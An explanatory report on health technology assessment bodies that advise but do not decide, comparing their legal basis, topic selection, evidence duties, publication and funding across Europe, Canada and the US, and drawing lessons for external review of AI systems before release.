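# Technology assessment bodies that advise but do not decide, and what they offer for reviewing AI before release

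## What is a technology assessment body that can advise but not decide?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic evaluation of a medicine, device, test or service to inform decisions on its use or funding. Governments and public insurers in most rich countries maintain bodies that do this work, and many of these bodies are advisory-only, meaning that their conclusions do not bind the payer, the regulator or the company that made the product. An advisory-only body gathers and judges the evidence on a new product, often recommends for or against it, and passes the file to a ministry, an insurer or a hospital service, which is free to decide differently.

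Health technology assessment (HTA) took shape in the United States and Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Health Technology Assessment in Osteoporosis*, and governments founded agencies to advise them on containing costs and on the effects of new technology. *The new definition of health technology assessment* (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, 2020) presented the definition now in general use. Under it, HTA draws on several disciplines and uses explicit methods to determine a technology's value in order to inform decision-making. The word "value" has caused a good deal of trouble, although seven networks, professional societies and editorial groups agreed on the wording, according to the HTA Glossary's entry *health technology assessment*.

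### One medicine, three institutions

*Challenges and reforms in Spain's health technology assessment system* (Pinilla-Dominguez and Pinilla-Dominguez, 2025) uses official records to trace new cancer medicines that reached Spain between 2019 and 2022. A regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), first weighed each medicine's benefits against its risks in a single procedure for the whole European Union. A medicine can pass that test without being better than the treatment doctors already prescribe.

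HTA bodies assessed whether the medicine was better, and for which patients. In Spain the national medicines agency published a "therapeutic positioning report" on the medicine's efficacy, safety and possible place in the national health service. The report was meant to be the main source for the payer's decision, but the payer was a separate institution, the Interministerial Pricing Committee for Medicines. The committee had to justify each decision by criteria written into law, including the severity of the disease, therapeutic value, the effect on the public budget and whether an alternative was available at the same price or less.

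Pinilla-Dominguez and Pinilla-Dominguez matched 253 of the committee's decisions to a published report. The committee agreed to fund 110 of the products, some with restrictions. Only 24 decisions mentioned the report in their conclusions, and 23 of those were unfavourable. A report may influence a committee that doesn't cite it, so the count measures only visible use. Still, when the committee turned a product down, it mostly gave budgetary reasons or pointed to a cheaper alternative, and very few of the reports contained a budget analysis.

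Payers want a second opinion after the regulator's because they have a fixed sum to spend. They use health technology assessment (HTA) to find out what a product adds to current care, according to EUPATI (2016), a European programme that educates patients about medicines. Gsteiger, Bucher and colleagues (2024) add in *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal* that regulators' and payers' decisions affect different people. A patient who takes a newly authorised drug bears the risk personally, so regulators have reason to follow patients' own tolerance for risk. When a public system pays for the drug, everyone who depends on that system loses whatever else the money would have bought. The public's attitude to uncertainty therefore matters at this stage, and it may be stricter.

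Since 2025, under a 2021 regulation, EU member states have produced joint clinical assessments of cancer medicines entering the European Union. These are EU-level reports on the medicines' clinical evidence. National authorities must consider them, but they still decide what each medicine is worth and whether to pay for it.

### Assessment, appraisal, decision

Reviewing a health product involves three separate acts, which are assessment, appraisal and decision. Assessment gathers and judges the evidence, including what the trials measured, how large the effect was and how far to trust it. Appraisal weighs the value of those findings for a particular health system and its patients. Decision is the choice to adopt, refuse or restrict the product. Suppose a trial shows a gain of three months in survival, with a wide margin of error and more side effects. Establishing those facts is assessment.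 Calling three months a considerable benefit for people with no other option is appraisal, and agreeing to pay the asking price is decision.

Some countries grade their appraisals on a scale. Germany's Federal Joint Committee rates the added benefit of a medicine in six categories, from "major" to "less benefit", and the French National Authority for Health uses five levels. Gsteiger and colleagues point out that the French ratings correlate only weakly with two scales of clinical benefit from societies of cancer specialists, and infer that the ratings reflect more than clinical judgement.

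These terms are used more loosely than this account suggests. Gsteiger and colleagues collected eleven published pairs of definitions and found no agreed boundary. The HTA Glossary's definition of assessment includes social, economic and ethical consequences, while the European drug industry's association limits it to a "factual" assessment of relative effectiveness. None of the definitions covers how to treat uncertainty when valuing a product, even though deciding how much uncertainty to accept is among the hardest parts of the job.

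Advisory bodies differ in how far they go toward a decision. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) evaluates the evidence and leaves appraisal to others. The Scottish Medicines Consortium goes further, with a committee that deliberates and recommends, but it does not make the final decision either.

### How common the advisory role is

In *Similarities and differences in Health Technology Assessment systems*, Fontrier, Visintin and Kanavos (2021) mapped health technology assessment bodies in the EU countries, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, using official websites and checking the results with experts. They identified 63 bodies in 32 countries. Of these, 52% had an advisory role, 73% were independent, and 81% produced outcomes that were not legally binding.

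The gap between 52% and 81% means that, if each body counts once, at least 29% of them have a role other than advice but produce findings that nobody is legally obliged to follow. Even among bodies whose official task goes beyond advising, most produce findings without legal force.

*The global landscape of country-level health technology assessment processes* (Mirelman, Goel and Tan-Torres Edejer, 2025) reports a World Health Organization survey that 104 countries answered in 2020 and 2021 about their formal processes for health decisions. In 54 countries, the law required decision-makers to consider the results. The results were binding in 32 countries and not binding in 17, while the other 55 gave no usable answer on this question. Binding results were therefore in the majority among the countries that answered it, though they made up only 31% of all 104.

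The two studies probably differ because Fontrier and colleagues classified bodies, while Mirelman and colleagues asked officials about a whole national process. That process may well end in a binding decision even where the agency that wrote the assessment could only advise.

Germany shows the same difficulty within a single country. EUPATI's *HTA and decision-making* explains that IQWiG evaluates a product, and the Federal Joint Committee, on which insurers, hospitals, doctors and dentists have seats, then appraises it and decides. Oortwijn, Jansen and Baltussen (2021), in *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design*, compared eight countries and labelled six advisory (Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Scotland and Thailand) and two binding (Germany and the United Kingdom). They named IQWiG as the German HTA body but examined the Federal Joint Committee's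 mandate. If they had examined IQWiG's mandate, they would have labelled Germany advisory. Fontrier and colleagues (2022), in a published correction to their article, treat both organisations as German HTA bodies, so Germany appears in their count twice.

Definitions add to the confusion. *Mapping of HTA national organisations, programmes and processes in EU* (Chamova, 2017) lists Germany as both "obligatory", for the Federal Joint Committee, and "advisory", for IQWiG. "Obligatory" here means that the law requires an assessment before a decision, not that anyone must follow the result. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is also on both lists, as obligatory for medicines and advisory for devices. A statement that a country has "binding" or "mandatory" HTA is therefore clear only if it specifies the organisation, the products, and whether the law requires the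 assessment or compliance with it.

### Should evidence and decision be kept apart?

There is a principled case for having these bodies advise rather than decide, though the role may also be a compromise with politicians unwilling to give up control. A country's wealth and politics affect how much it should pay for another three months of life, but not whether a trial was well run. Gsteiger and colleagues base their argument on this contrast, which they call a science/value dichotomy, and they want different institutions to lead the scientific and value stages.

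Their main example is the indirect comparison, in which analysts compare two drugs that have never been tested against each other by using trials of each drug against a third treatment. If one country rejects such a comparison as unsound while another bases a major funding decision on it, at least one has made a scientific mistake. If both accept the comparison but decide differently because one is poorer or gives more weight to severe disease, neither has made a mistake.

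Accountability is another reason to separate assessment from decision. Refusing an effective drug because it costs too much deprives identifiable patients for the sake of others, and a minister or an insurer can be made to answer for that in a way that a team of statisticians cannot. Separation also makes the reason for a refusal harder to disguise, because a payer who finds a drug unaffordable cannot easily pretend that it does not work when a published independent assessment shows that it does. Assessors are protected too, since they have less reason to bias their reading of the evidence towards the answer that the budget requires.

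European law has adopted this principle in Article 9 of the EU regulation, which bars joint clinical assessments from containing any "value judgement" or any conclusion on a product's overall added value. The scope of the ban is disputed. Guidance from the member states' coordinating group lets each state decide even whether a comparison between treatments is valid. Gsteiger and colleagues object that validity is a scientific question that Europe should settle once. Two of the four work for the drug makers Roche and AstraZeneca, which have an interest in defending their evidence once rather than in every member state. Their argument still holds, though, because nobody has explained why the soundness of a method should differ between countries.

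The dichotomy runs into difficulty earlier, when somebody chooses what to study. HTA bodies frame their questions in a standard form, PICO (population, intervention, comparator and outcomes), and each element can change the answer. A new drug that looks impressive compared with no treatment may look pointless compared with a cheap generic. If the outcomes include survival but not fatigue, a treatment that leaves people alive but exhausted scores well. No trial result can show that survival matters more than fatigue, so whoever chooses the outcomes has already made part of the appraisal, usually with less publicity than the appraisal committee gets.

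Gsteiger and colleagues concede that choosing which costs and effects to include in a cost-effectiveness model may involve social value judgements. They also expect European agreement on the PICO to be harder to reach than agreement on methods, as one would predict if the value judgements were made in the PICO. But they argue that a large scientific core remains. They cite a comparison of economic evaluations of cancer drugs in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, in which the agencies raised similar criticisms of the models companies submitted. This is weaker support than it looks, because the three agencies also work from largely similar guidelines, and their agreement could come from shared conventions rather than shared science.

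Oortwijn and colleagues take the opposite approach, arguing that a committee has to make social and scientific judgements in all its tasks, including framing the question. For legitimacy, they rely less on a clean division of labour and more on procedure, which means involving those affected, giving reasons openly and providing a right of appeal. The definition of HTA supports their view, since determining "value" requires value judgements.

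Advice can be only partly separated from decision. Once the question is set, judging whether the evidence answers it is largely a technical task, and there are good reasons to keep payers and politicians out of it. But an advisory body that chooses which alternatives to compare a technology with, and which outcomes to count, has some of the power to decide, whatever its legal role. The case for leaving decisions to accountable institutions applies to those choices too.

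### Pre-deployment review of an AI system

Pre-deployment review is an outside evaluation of a product before it is released or enters routine use. It does not include the developer's own testing or the monitoring of a system already in use. With AI, "deployment" can mean two different events. A hospital deploys an AI tool when its radiologists start using it to read scans. A company deploys a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, when it makes the model available to customers.

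The hospital's tool can go through the same stages as the cancer medicine, with a device regulator, an HTA body and a payer each considering it. Much of that process doesn't exist for the general-purpose model. No single payer can keep it from the public by declining to fund it, and where no authority licenses such models, the developer alone decides whether to release it. A payer has a reason to welcome an unfavourable HTA report, because refusal saves money, but a developer that acts on an unfavourable review stands to lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

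The three acts of assessment, appraisal and decision carry over to AI fairly easily. Assessors establish what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail, appraisers weigh whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and the decision is to release, delay or restrict the model. The problem of choosing a comparator carries over too. When reviewers measure how much a model would help a beginner do something dangerous, the effect may be large if the baseline is a beginner with no help, but close to zero if the baseline is a beginner who already has a search engine and last year's model. Reviewers cannot tell from the test results which baseline is right.

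## How are these bodies designed, and what gives their advice force?

Advisory bodies with the same formal status can differ greatly in influence. A minister may wait for one body's report before deciding on a new medicine, while a payer may never read another's. Much of the difference comes from choices that governments or private founders make when they set up a body. These include its legal basis, who picks its topics, whether developers must submit evidence, who sits on its committee, how long it has, what it publishes, who funds it, and what the recipient must do with its advice.

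Six cases cover most of the range of designs. Canada's Drug Agency advises the provinces' public drug plans, which then negotiate prices together. Germany's IQWiG reports to the Federal Joint Committee, which decides. The EU joint clinical assessment serves all member states at once. The Dutch National Health Care Institute advises the health minister. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) in the United States is a private organisation without a public mandate. In Hungary, state experts have written confidential reports for a payer that could disregard them. In England, by contrast, the health service must pay for what NICE recommends in its "technology appraisals", though it need not do so for most of NICE's other guidance.

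### Legal basis

Germany's parliament wrote IQWiG's tasks into the Social Code, and since 2011 section 35a has required an assessment of the added benefit of new medicines. The Dutch institute works under the Health Insurance Act. Canada's Drug Agency has no comparable statute. The federal, provincial and territorial governments set it up as a not-for-profit corporation and agreed to use its reviews, apart from Quebec, which has its own institute. ICER has no statute, and no client has promised to consider its advice. One large potential user, the federal Medicare programme for older Americans, is not allowed to base its coverage on a threshold of cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or its equivalent, which is the measure ICER uses for its price benchmarks.

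European cooperation on health technology assessment (HTA) was voluntary before it had a legal basis. *Advancing cooperation in Health Technology Assessment in Europe* (Urbina, Adams and colleagues, 2024), written from inside several national HTA bodies, describes how these bodies worked together for more than two decades in projects that the EU co-financed. Regulation 2021/2282 (European Union, 2021), adopted in December of that year, put the work under a permanent Coordination Group of member states and gave duties to developers and national authorities. The regulation applies directly in every member state, so it did not need national legislation to take effect.

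Legal standing alone does not give advice influence. Hungary had a formal assessment procedure, but *When health technology assessment is confidential and experts have no power* (Csanádi and colleagues, 2019) describes its assessments as confidential and its experts as powerless. Canada's provinces have no legal duty to use the shared review, but it still influences them because each would otherwise have to produce its own.

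Bodies also differ in whether their remit ties them to a particular decision. Chamova found that in most EU countries with two or more HTA bodies in 2017, only one had a formal remit to assess medicines for pricing or reimbursement, and that body often had the power to decide as well. The others could produce sound reports that were not tied to any decision.

### Who picks the topics?

A payer or developer that picks the topics can keep an awkward product away from the reviewers. Legislators can prevent this by requiring review of whole categories of product. Under Article 7 of the EU regulation, joint assessment became compulsory on 12 January 2025 for new cancer medicines and for advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments. Medicines for rare diseases follow in January 2028 and most other new medicines in January 2030. The Commission can require earlier assessment of a medicine,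 for instance if it could address an unmet medical need or a public health emergency. Germany also works by category and reviews nearly every medicine with a new active substance.

The EU left itself more discretion over medical devices. At least every two years, the Commission selects some of the high-risk devices and diagnostic tests on which EU expert panels have already given a view. It must first ask the Coordination Group for a recommendation. One of the six possible grounds for selection is that the product contains AI software. The 2027 programme includes 30 to 35 planned assessments of new medicines but only four to six of devices and tests, according to Digi24's *Noi speranțe pentru bolnavii de cancer* (2026).

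In Canada a review usually starts when the company applies, which gives the company control over timing, although the drug plans can also request one. The Dutch minister keeps very expensive hospital medicines out of the insured package until the institute has assessed them and the ministry has negotiated a price, an arrangement called the "lock". The minister therefore chooses what to review, but mainly on the basis of expected cost, which makes it harder to avoid an unwelcome report. ICER chooses its own topics and can review a drug against its maker's wishes, but no payer has to wait for the result.

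### Must developers submit evidence?

Before the EU regulation took effect, thirteen national HTA bodies formed a consortium, EUnetHTA 21, to test the planned procedure for two years from September 2021. It completed two pilot assessments of medical devices but could not run a full pilot on a medicine because, Urbina and colleagues report, the developers submitted no evidence. Instead, it ran three exercises in scoping, the stage that sets the question an assessment will answer, using medicines that had just received a favourable opinion from the EMA, the European regulator. The makers of those medicines had little to gain from taking part, since no national authority was obliged to use the result.

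Developers must now submit a dossier. The Commission sends the developer the agreed scope and a deadline, which falls at least 45 days before the EMA's scientific committee expects to give its opinion. The dossier must include all available studies that could inform the assessment, with enough documentation for the assessors to check the analyses. If it falls short, the Commission asks once more. If the developer fails again, the Coordination Group must stop the assessment.

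The Coordination Group had already stopped three of the 18 joint assessments begun by late June 2026, according to *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026). Becaris Publishing reports that one developer had withdrawn its application to the EMA. The other two, with a cell therapy for melanoma and a drug for two rare soft-tissue cancers, had sent dossiers that were still deficient after the second request.

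Article 10 attaches no fine to such a failure. The Commission publishes a statement of its reasons, which national authorities must consider, and the developer loses the main benefit of the system, submitting its data only once. Normally a member state may not ask for evidence the developer has already filed at EU level, but that protection lapses after a discontinuation, and the company may face a series of national requests.

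German law penalizes companies more heavily for not submitting evidence. If a company files no dossier, or an incomplete one, the Federal Joint Committee treats the medicine's added benefit as unproven, and the negotiated price then normally cannot exceed the cost of existing treatment. NICE ends an appraisal when the company submits nothing, so the company gets no recommendation and no guaranteed funding. ICER can only invite manufacturers to share data. Otherwise it relies on published trials and regulators' documents, which works for a drug with several large published trials but much less well for one whose key results the company has not released.

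A duty to submit evidence also covers only evidence that exists. The first joint report concerned tovorafenib (Ojemda), a medicine for a slow-growing brain tumour in children. Vidal's *Médicament : publication du tout premier rapport d'évaluation conjointe européenne* (2026) explains that member states' needs produced eight PICO questions, but data were available for only one. The trial behind that data had no control group, so the assessors had to consider a statistical comparison with patients from a separate study of other drugs, and they warned of major uncertainties.

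Legislators tried to address this by letting developers ask for a joint scientific consultation while they are still planning their studies. National assessors advise on comparators, outcomes and patients. The advice binds neither side, but a company that ignores it risks running a trial that doesn't meet the assessors' needs. The 2027 programme provides for 11 to 16 such consultations on medicines, according to Digi24.

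### Who sits on the committee?

Member states designate the members of the EU Coordination Group, and each state has one vote. For each assessment, a subgroup appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different countries. Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) led the work on tovorafenib, with IQWiG as co-assessor (NCPE, *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation*, 2026). Except in justified cases, anyone who advised the developer on a product at the planning stage may not assess it. Representatives and outside experts may not have industry interests that could affect their independence.

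Developers see the draft, but they may point out only factual errors and confidential information, and may not comment on the results. This is stricter than in Germany, where companies can respond in writing to IQWiG's published assessment and argue their case at a hearing before the Federal Joint Committee.

The Coordination Group takes most decisions by simple majority when it cannot reach consensus, and it adopts its annual programme by qualified majority. If members still disagree on the science in an assessment report, however, the report includes the dissenting opinions with their grounds and counts as endorsed. A majority therefore cannot vote down a minority on a scientific question, and one state cannot block publication. The drawback is that a national authority may receive two readings of the same evidence and choose the convenient one.

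Most of the national bodies put individuals on their committees. The Canadian committees include doctors, economists and members of the public, who deliberate on the agency's review and issue a recommendation. The Dutch institute uses one panel to judge the science and another to weigh whether society should pay. ICER convenes panels of doctors, researchers and patient advocates who vote in public.

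Germany's design depends on separating the people who assess the evidence from those who decide. IQWiG carries out its assessments with its own staff and outside experts. The Federal Joint Committee makes the decision, with five votes for insurers, five for hospitals, doctors and dentists, and three for impartial members. Patient representatives can speak and propose but not vote. Because the organisations that will have to pay for a medicine or prescribe it take part in the decision, they are less likely to resist it later. They also have interests in the outcome, so IQWiG's separate report lets outsiders check whether the committee has strayed from the evidence.

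### Deadlines, and what happens in the meantime

Under the EU regulation, the Coordination Group must endorse a joint report within 30 days of the medicine's marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it. The Commission then has ten working days to check whether the report complies with the procedure. Tovorafenib received its authorisation in April 2026, the group approved the report on 30 April, and the Commission published it on 9 June. At least one later report came faster. Senaparib, a medicine for ovarian cancer, received its authorisation on 12 November 2026, and the Commission published the report on 1 December.

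Few assessments have been finished so far. *Commission publishes joint clinical assessment reports on two new lung cancer medicines* (Winn, 2026) announced two more in July. The report on senaparib was the sixth, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026). Six reports in nearly two years is slow, but the joint work follows the timetable of marketing applications, and the first eligible applications arrived only in 2025. The work was also meant to start small and expand after three years, according to a recital in the regulation.

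Who is harmed by a late review depends on whether insurers pay for the product in the meantime. In Germany a company can launch a medicine at its own price, and the insurers pay from the first day. IQWiG publishes its assessment about three months after the launch, and the Federal Joint Committee decides about three months later. Any delay costs the insurers money. Under the Dutch lock, insurers don't pay until the review and negotiation are over, so a delay means the company loses sales and patients may go without treatment. The company therefore has a reason to send a complete file early. Patients waiting for the medicine are also likely to put pressure on the minister, who may then settle for a worse price.

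European legislators chose not to make review a condition of sale for devices. Joint assessments may take place after a device is on the market, and they must not delay its CE marking, the sign that it meets EU product rules. The regulation's recitals justify this on the grounds that devices reach the market in a decentralised way and that the necessary evidence may appear only after launch. For the same reasons, compulsory review before release would be harder to design for software that changes often.

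### Publication

The Commission must publish each joint report that complies with the procedure. If a report still fails the procedural check after a second endorsement, it goes onto a secure intranet for the member states, and the public gets only a summary in the annual report. This exception covers only procedure, so the Commission cannot withhold a report because it dislikes the findings.

National practice varies much more. *Information availability among the 34 authorities and bodies in the JCA subgroup*, a conference abstract with data collected up to April 2026, covers the bodies that take part in joint assessments of medicines. Only 18 of the 34 publish their reports, and 15 publish detailed reasons for the recommendation or decision. Elsewhere, an outsider may see a joint European report and then a national decision, with no public record connecting them.

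Canada's Drug Agency publishes its recommendations with reasons, after removing confidential material, and invites comment on drafts. IQWiG and ICER publish full reports. Hungary keeps its experts' advice confidential, which weakens their influence. A payer that rejects public advice has to explain itself to the patients, doctors and journalists who have read it, but it can reject secret advice without anyone outside the process knowing. EU law requires states to give a company reasons for refusing to reimburse its medicine, so secrecy mainly disadvantages people outside the company and the payer.

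Publication also has drawbacks. Companies offer confidential discounts, and publishing them would discourage future offers, so bodies usually black out the price. Readers can then see the clinical judgement but cannot check the economic one.

### Funding

IQWiG is funded by a levy on treatment under statutory health insurance, which protects it from annual bargaining with a ministry. Canada's Drug Agency receives government funding and fees from companies that apply for reviews. NICE also charges companies for its appraisals. The Dutch institute depends on public money, while ICER gets most of its money from foundation grants and smaller sums from drug makers and insurers.

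The EU budget pays for the joint assessments. The regulation's drafters considered fees for scientific consultations, which they described as a way to secure the Coordination Group's independence, and asked the Commission to look into them by January 2028. But a fee threatens independence when the company can take its business to a more lenient reviewer, or when the reviewer needs the company to come back. The risk is much lower when the law names a single reviewer and sets the fee, although the reviewer may still feel pressure to work quickly for paying companies.

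### What must the recipient do with the advice?

Nobody has to follow ICER's advice or respond to it. American insurers may use its price benchmarks in negotiations, and drug makers may dispute them.

The Canadian plans are also free to list a medicine that the agency has rejected or to refuse one that it has recommended. The agency's advice gains weight in the price negotiations that follow, which the provinces and territories conduct jointly through the pan-Canadian Pharmaceutical Alliance. Many of the agency's positive recommendations are conditional on a lower price, so the negotiators can point to a published judgement that the drug isn't worth its list price. If they reach agreement, they sign a letter of intent with the company, but each plan still decides whether to list the drug. Similarly, the Dutch institute may advise the minister to admit a medicine only if its price falls by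 a stated percentage, which gives the ministry a target for its negotiation.

German law goes further and requires the Federal Joint Committee to take IQWiG's recommendations into account. The committee may disagree with IQWiG on the size of the added benefit, but it publishes the reasons for its decisions, so the disagreement is public. The committee's decision is then the starting point for the price negotiation between the insurers and the company.

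Under Article 13 of the EU regulation, the joint report must be given "due consideration". What that means depends partly on Article 9, which bans value judgements and limits the report to the product's relative effects on the chosen outcomes and how certain those effects are. The assessors of senaparib, for instance, could report that it significantly delayed disease progression compared with placebo in patients without certain mutations, that severe side effects were more common, and that the data for comparing it with similar drugs were weak. They could not say whether the drug was a worthwhile advance.

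A state that carries out its own HTA on the same product has several concrete obligations under Article 13:

- It must give due consideration to the joint report, or to the statement of discontinuation if there is no report.
- It must attach the report and the developer's dossier to its national documents.
- It may not ask the developer for evidence already submitted at EU level.
- It must share any relevant new evidence that it receives from the developer.
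- Within 30 days of finishing, it must inform the Coordination Group how it considered the joint report.

The Commission then publishes a yearly overview of how states have used the reports. To strengthen the states' obligations, negotiators added the duties to attach the report and to account for its use, according to a European Parliament summary.

These duties do not oblige a state to reach any particular conclusion, and Article 13 lets each state decide which parts of the report are relevant to its own health system. They apply only "when carrying out a national HTA", so a state that reimburses or refuses a medicine without one need not consider the joint report. Each state tells the Coordination Group how it used the report, but only the Commission's overview is guaranteed to be published. A state need not publish its reasons for departing from the joint findings, which a full duty to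 respond would require.

Because the joint report contains no recommendation, a state cannot disobey it. One state could read the tovorafenib report as showing a promising drug for sick children, another could read it as showing nothing reliable, and both could truthfully say that they had considered it. The regulation makes the evidence hard to ignore, but whether it changes decisions will depend on national bodies such as Germany's Federal Joint Committee (G-BA). The committee has announced in *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* that it is including the first joint report in its own assessment.

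### NICE's funding duty

NICE issues some advice that carries a duty to fund and some that does not. When it recommends a treatment in technology appraisal guidance, or in its guidance for highly specialised treatments of very rare diseases, the National Health Service (NHS) in England must make funding available, normally within three months. Its clinical guidelines and most of its guidance on devices carry no such duty. Doctors and managers are expected to take them into account, but a local health service that lacks the money can put off acting on them.

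A positive appraisal obliges the NHS to pay, while a negative one removes that obligation but still allows local services to fund the treatment. The duty to pay makes NICE responsible for consequences that a purely advisory body can leave to others, because money for a new drug has to come from other uses. The NHS can ask for more time to carry out very expensive recommendations.

In 2025 the government promised to extend the funding duty beyond medicines. By law, the duty already applied automatically to any intervention recommended in technology appraisal guidance, including devices and diagnostics, as the Department of Health and Social Care explained in a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. NICE had appraised a few devices, such as insulin pumps, but most devices and digital products were not covered because NICE sent them through other programmes. Digital Health's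 *NICE welcomes the equal treatment of health tech with medicines* reports that Sam Roberts, then chief executive of NICE, welcomed the plan and said that a clear route to funding had until then applied only to medicines, which was true of usual practice but not of the law.

The extension therefore sends more products through the appraisal route. In December 2025 NICE added detail on devices, diagnostics and digital technologies to its appraisal manual. The National HealthTech Access Programme followed in February 2026 (Digital Health, *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, 2026). The programme covers what NICE calls "a small selection of high-impact technologies". The first two topics are a swallowed sponge that collects cells to detect oesophageal cancer, and AI tools that help pathologists find prostate and breast cancer in tissue images. Ministers have referred two more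 topics, subject to further evidence, including AI for reading chest X-rays.

Other devices and digital tools stay in a separate HealthTech programme, which NICE formed by merging three older ones, and its guidance carries no funding duty. Devices in general no longer need to save money to be recommended, according to NICE's *Accelerating innovation*. More products may therefore receive favourable guidance in the coming years without a guarantee that hospitals will buy them. For a company selling an AI tool, the choice of programme may matter almost as much as the findings. Ministers refer topics for appraisal, so the government retains some control over which recommendations will bind the health service.

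### The cases compared

The table sets the six advisory cases beside NICE's technology appraisals.

| Design choice | Canada's Drug Agency | IQWiG, Germany | EU joint clinical assessment | Dutch National Health Care Institute | ICER, United States | Hungary, as studied in 2019 | NICE technology appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement among governments | Social Code | EU regulation | Health Insurance Act | None; private non-profit | Formal state procedure | Statute and regulations |
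| Who picks topics | Mainly companies, by applying | Law, plus commissions from the committee or ministry | Law for medicines; Commission for devices | Minister, for costly hospital medicines | ICER | Companies, by applying | Ministers refer topics |
| Developer's evidence | Part of the application | Compulsory; added benefit otherwise unproven | Compulsory; assessment otherwise stops | Company files a dossier | Voluntary | Part of the application | Needed; appraisal otherwise ends |
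| Who judges | Experts and members of the public | Staff and outside experts | State representatives; dissent goes into the report | A scientific and a societal panel | Independent panels, voting in public | Experts without power over the decision | Independent committee |
| Timing | Before plans decide on listing | About three months after launch | Within 30 days of authorisation | Before insurers pay, for medicines in the lock | Usually around US approval | Before the payer decides | Funding normally within three months of guidance |
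| Publication | Recommendations with reasons | Full reports | Full reports and summaries | Advice to the minister | Reports and votes | Confidential | Guidance with reasons |
| Funding | Governments and company fees | Levy on insured care | EU budget | Public money | Mainly foundations | Public money | Government and company fees |
| Recipient's duty | None; joint price negotiation follows | Committee must take the report into account | Consider it, attach it and report on its use | None; minister decides | None | None of practical effect | NHS must fund positive recommendations |

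## What do their evidence standards measure?

NICE's technology appraisals carry a duty to fund, so a good deal of public money depends on how NICE measures benefit. HTA bodies in most countries start by writing a precise question, looking for studies that answer it, estimating how much better the product is than existing care, and judging how far to trust the estimate. NICE and several others then convert the effect into QALYs and compare the gain with the extra cost. For most medicines, Germany instead puts the benefit into a category.

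In this invented example, a hospital group is considering an AI tool that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The figures are also made up.

### Writing the question

In PICO form, the hospital group's question might look like this:

- **Population:** adults whose family doctor has sent them for a chest X-ray because of a symptom such as a lasting cough.
- **Intervention:** a radiologist reading the X-ray with the tool's marks.
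- **Comparator:** a radiologist reading the X-ray alone.
- **Outcomes:** cancers found, unnecessary follow-up scans, survival and quality of life.

Many published studies of image-reading AI compare the software alone with a radiologist alone. Such a study would not answer this question, because the hospital group does not plan to remove the radiologist. A consultation draft of NICE's appraisal manual calls the choice of comparator "crucial" to both the clinical and the economic evidence, and makes the committee responsible for judging whether the choice is appropriate.

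EU member states have to agree on the questions for a joint clinical assessment. Urbina and colleagues describe the procedure that the EUnetHTA 21 consortium tested. Each country states in a survey which PICOs (population, intervention, comparator and outcomes) it needs, the assessors consolidate the answers, and the group validates the result. The procedure took a great deal of time in the pilots. Some partners had little practice in turning a policy question (should we fund this?) into a research question that a particular set of studies could answer, and the participants did not agree on basic terms. The consortium rewrote its guidance as a result.

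### Finding the studies and estimating the effect

Assessors fix their search terms and their rules for accepting studies before they look at the results, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient trial. Most of what a search returns is irrelevant. Angelis, Lange and Kanavos (2017) used this kind of search in *Using health technology assessment to assess the value of new medicines* to review how eight European countries assess medicines. They found 2,778 articles, read 255 in full and used 101. When they showed the results to their project partners, they learned that the literature on France, and to a lesser degree on Sweden, was out of date and in places contradicted actual practice. Studies of an AI tool can go out of date in the same way if its maker updates it every few months.

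Assessors also want unpublished data. In its HealthTech programme, NICE requests evidence from companies instead of taking formal submissions. If a company does not reply, the review still goes ahead, but the missing evidence may affect the recommendation. Companies may send their own economic models, but NICE may disregard any that its assessors cannot run in standard software.

The assessors use the studies they accept to estimate an effect, always as a difference from the comparator. Suppose the hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and 1,000 of the patients have lung cancer. Radiologists alone find 800 of these cancers. With the tool they find 820, but they also send about 100 more people for a CT scan that shows no cancer. A company could truthfully advertise either a 10% cut in missed cancers, from 200 to 180, or one extra cancer found in every 5,000 X-rays. A payer needs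 the second, absolute figure because costs rise with the number of X-rays.

Any estimate has a margin of error, which assessors usually express as a 95% confidence interval. In a study with only 200 cancers, a gain of two percentage points in the detection rate would be four extra detections, which could easily be chance.

The margin widens when assessors have to rely on an indirect comparison. If one trial tests medicine A against placebo and another tests medicine B against placebo, they subtract the results on a logarithmic scale:

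log (A versus B) = log (A versus placebo) − log (B versus placebo)

When assessors compare two medicines through separate placebo trials, the variances of the two estimates add. Suppose the death rate is 0.70 times the placebo rate on A (interval 0.57 to 0.86) and 0.80 times the placebo rate on B (0.66 to 0.97). Both medicines clearly work. The estimate for A against B is 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.875, but its interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.16, so A could be much better than B or somewhat worse. The method also assumes that the two trials enrolled patients who were similar in the respects that affect how well the medicines work, which assessors can only partly check.

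### How far to trust the estimate

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. It has four levels:

- **High:** the true effect is very probably close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may well be substantially different.
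- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

Assessors rate the evidence for each outcome separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low one. Assessors then lower the rating for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question, wide margins of error, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. When they need one overall rating, they use the lowest rating among the outcomes that matter most to the decision.

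Studies of a test's accuracy can also start at high certainty. But if the only study of the X-ray tool used stored images from another country, assessors would probably lower the rating because the patients and working conditions differ. They would probably lower it again if the study included few cancers, leaving low certainty that the tool finds extra cancers. The rating for survival would be lower still, because the study did not follow patients long enough to measure it.

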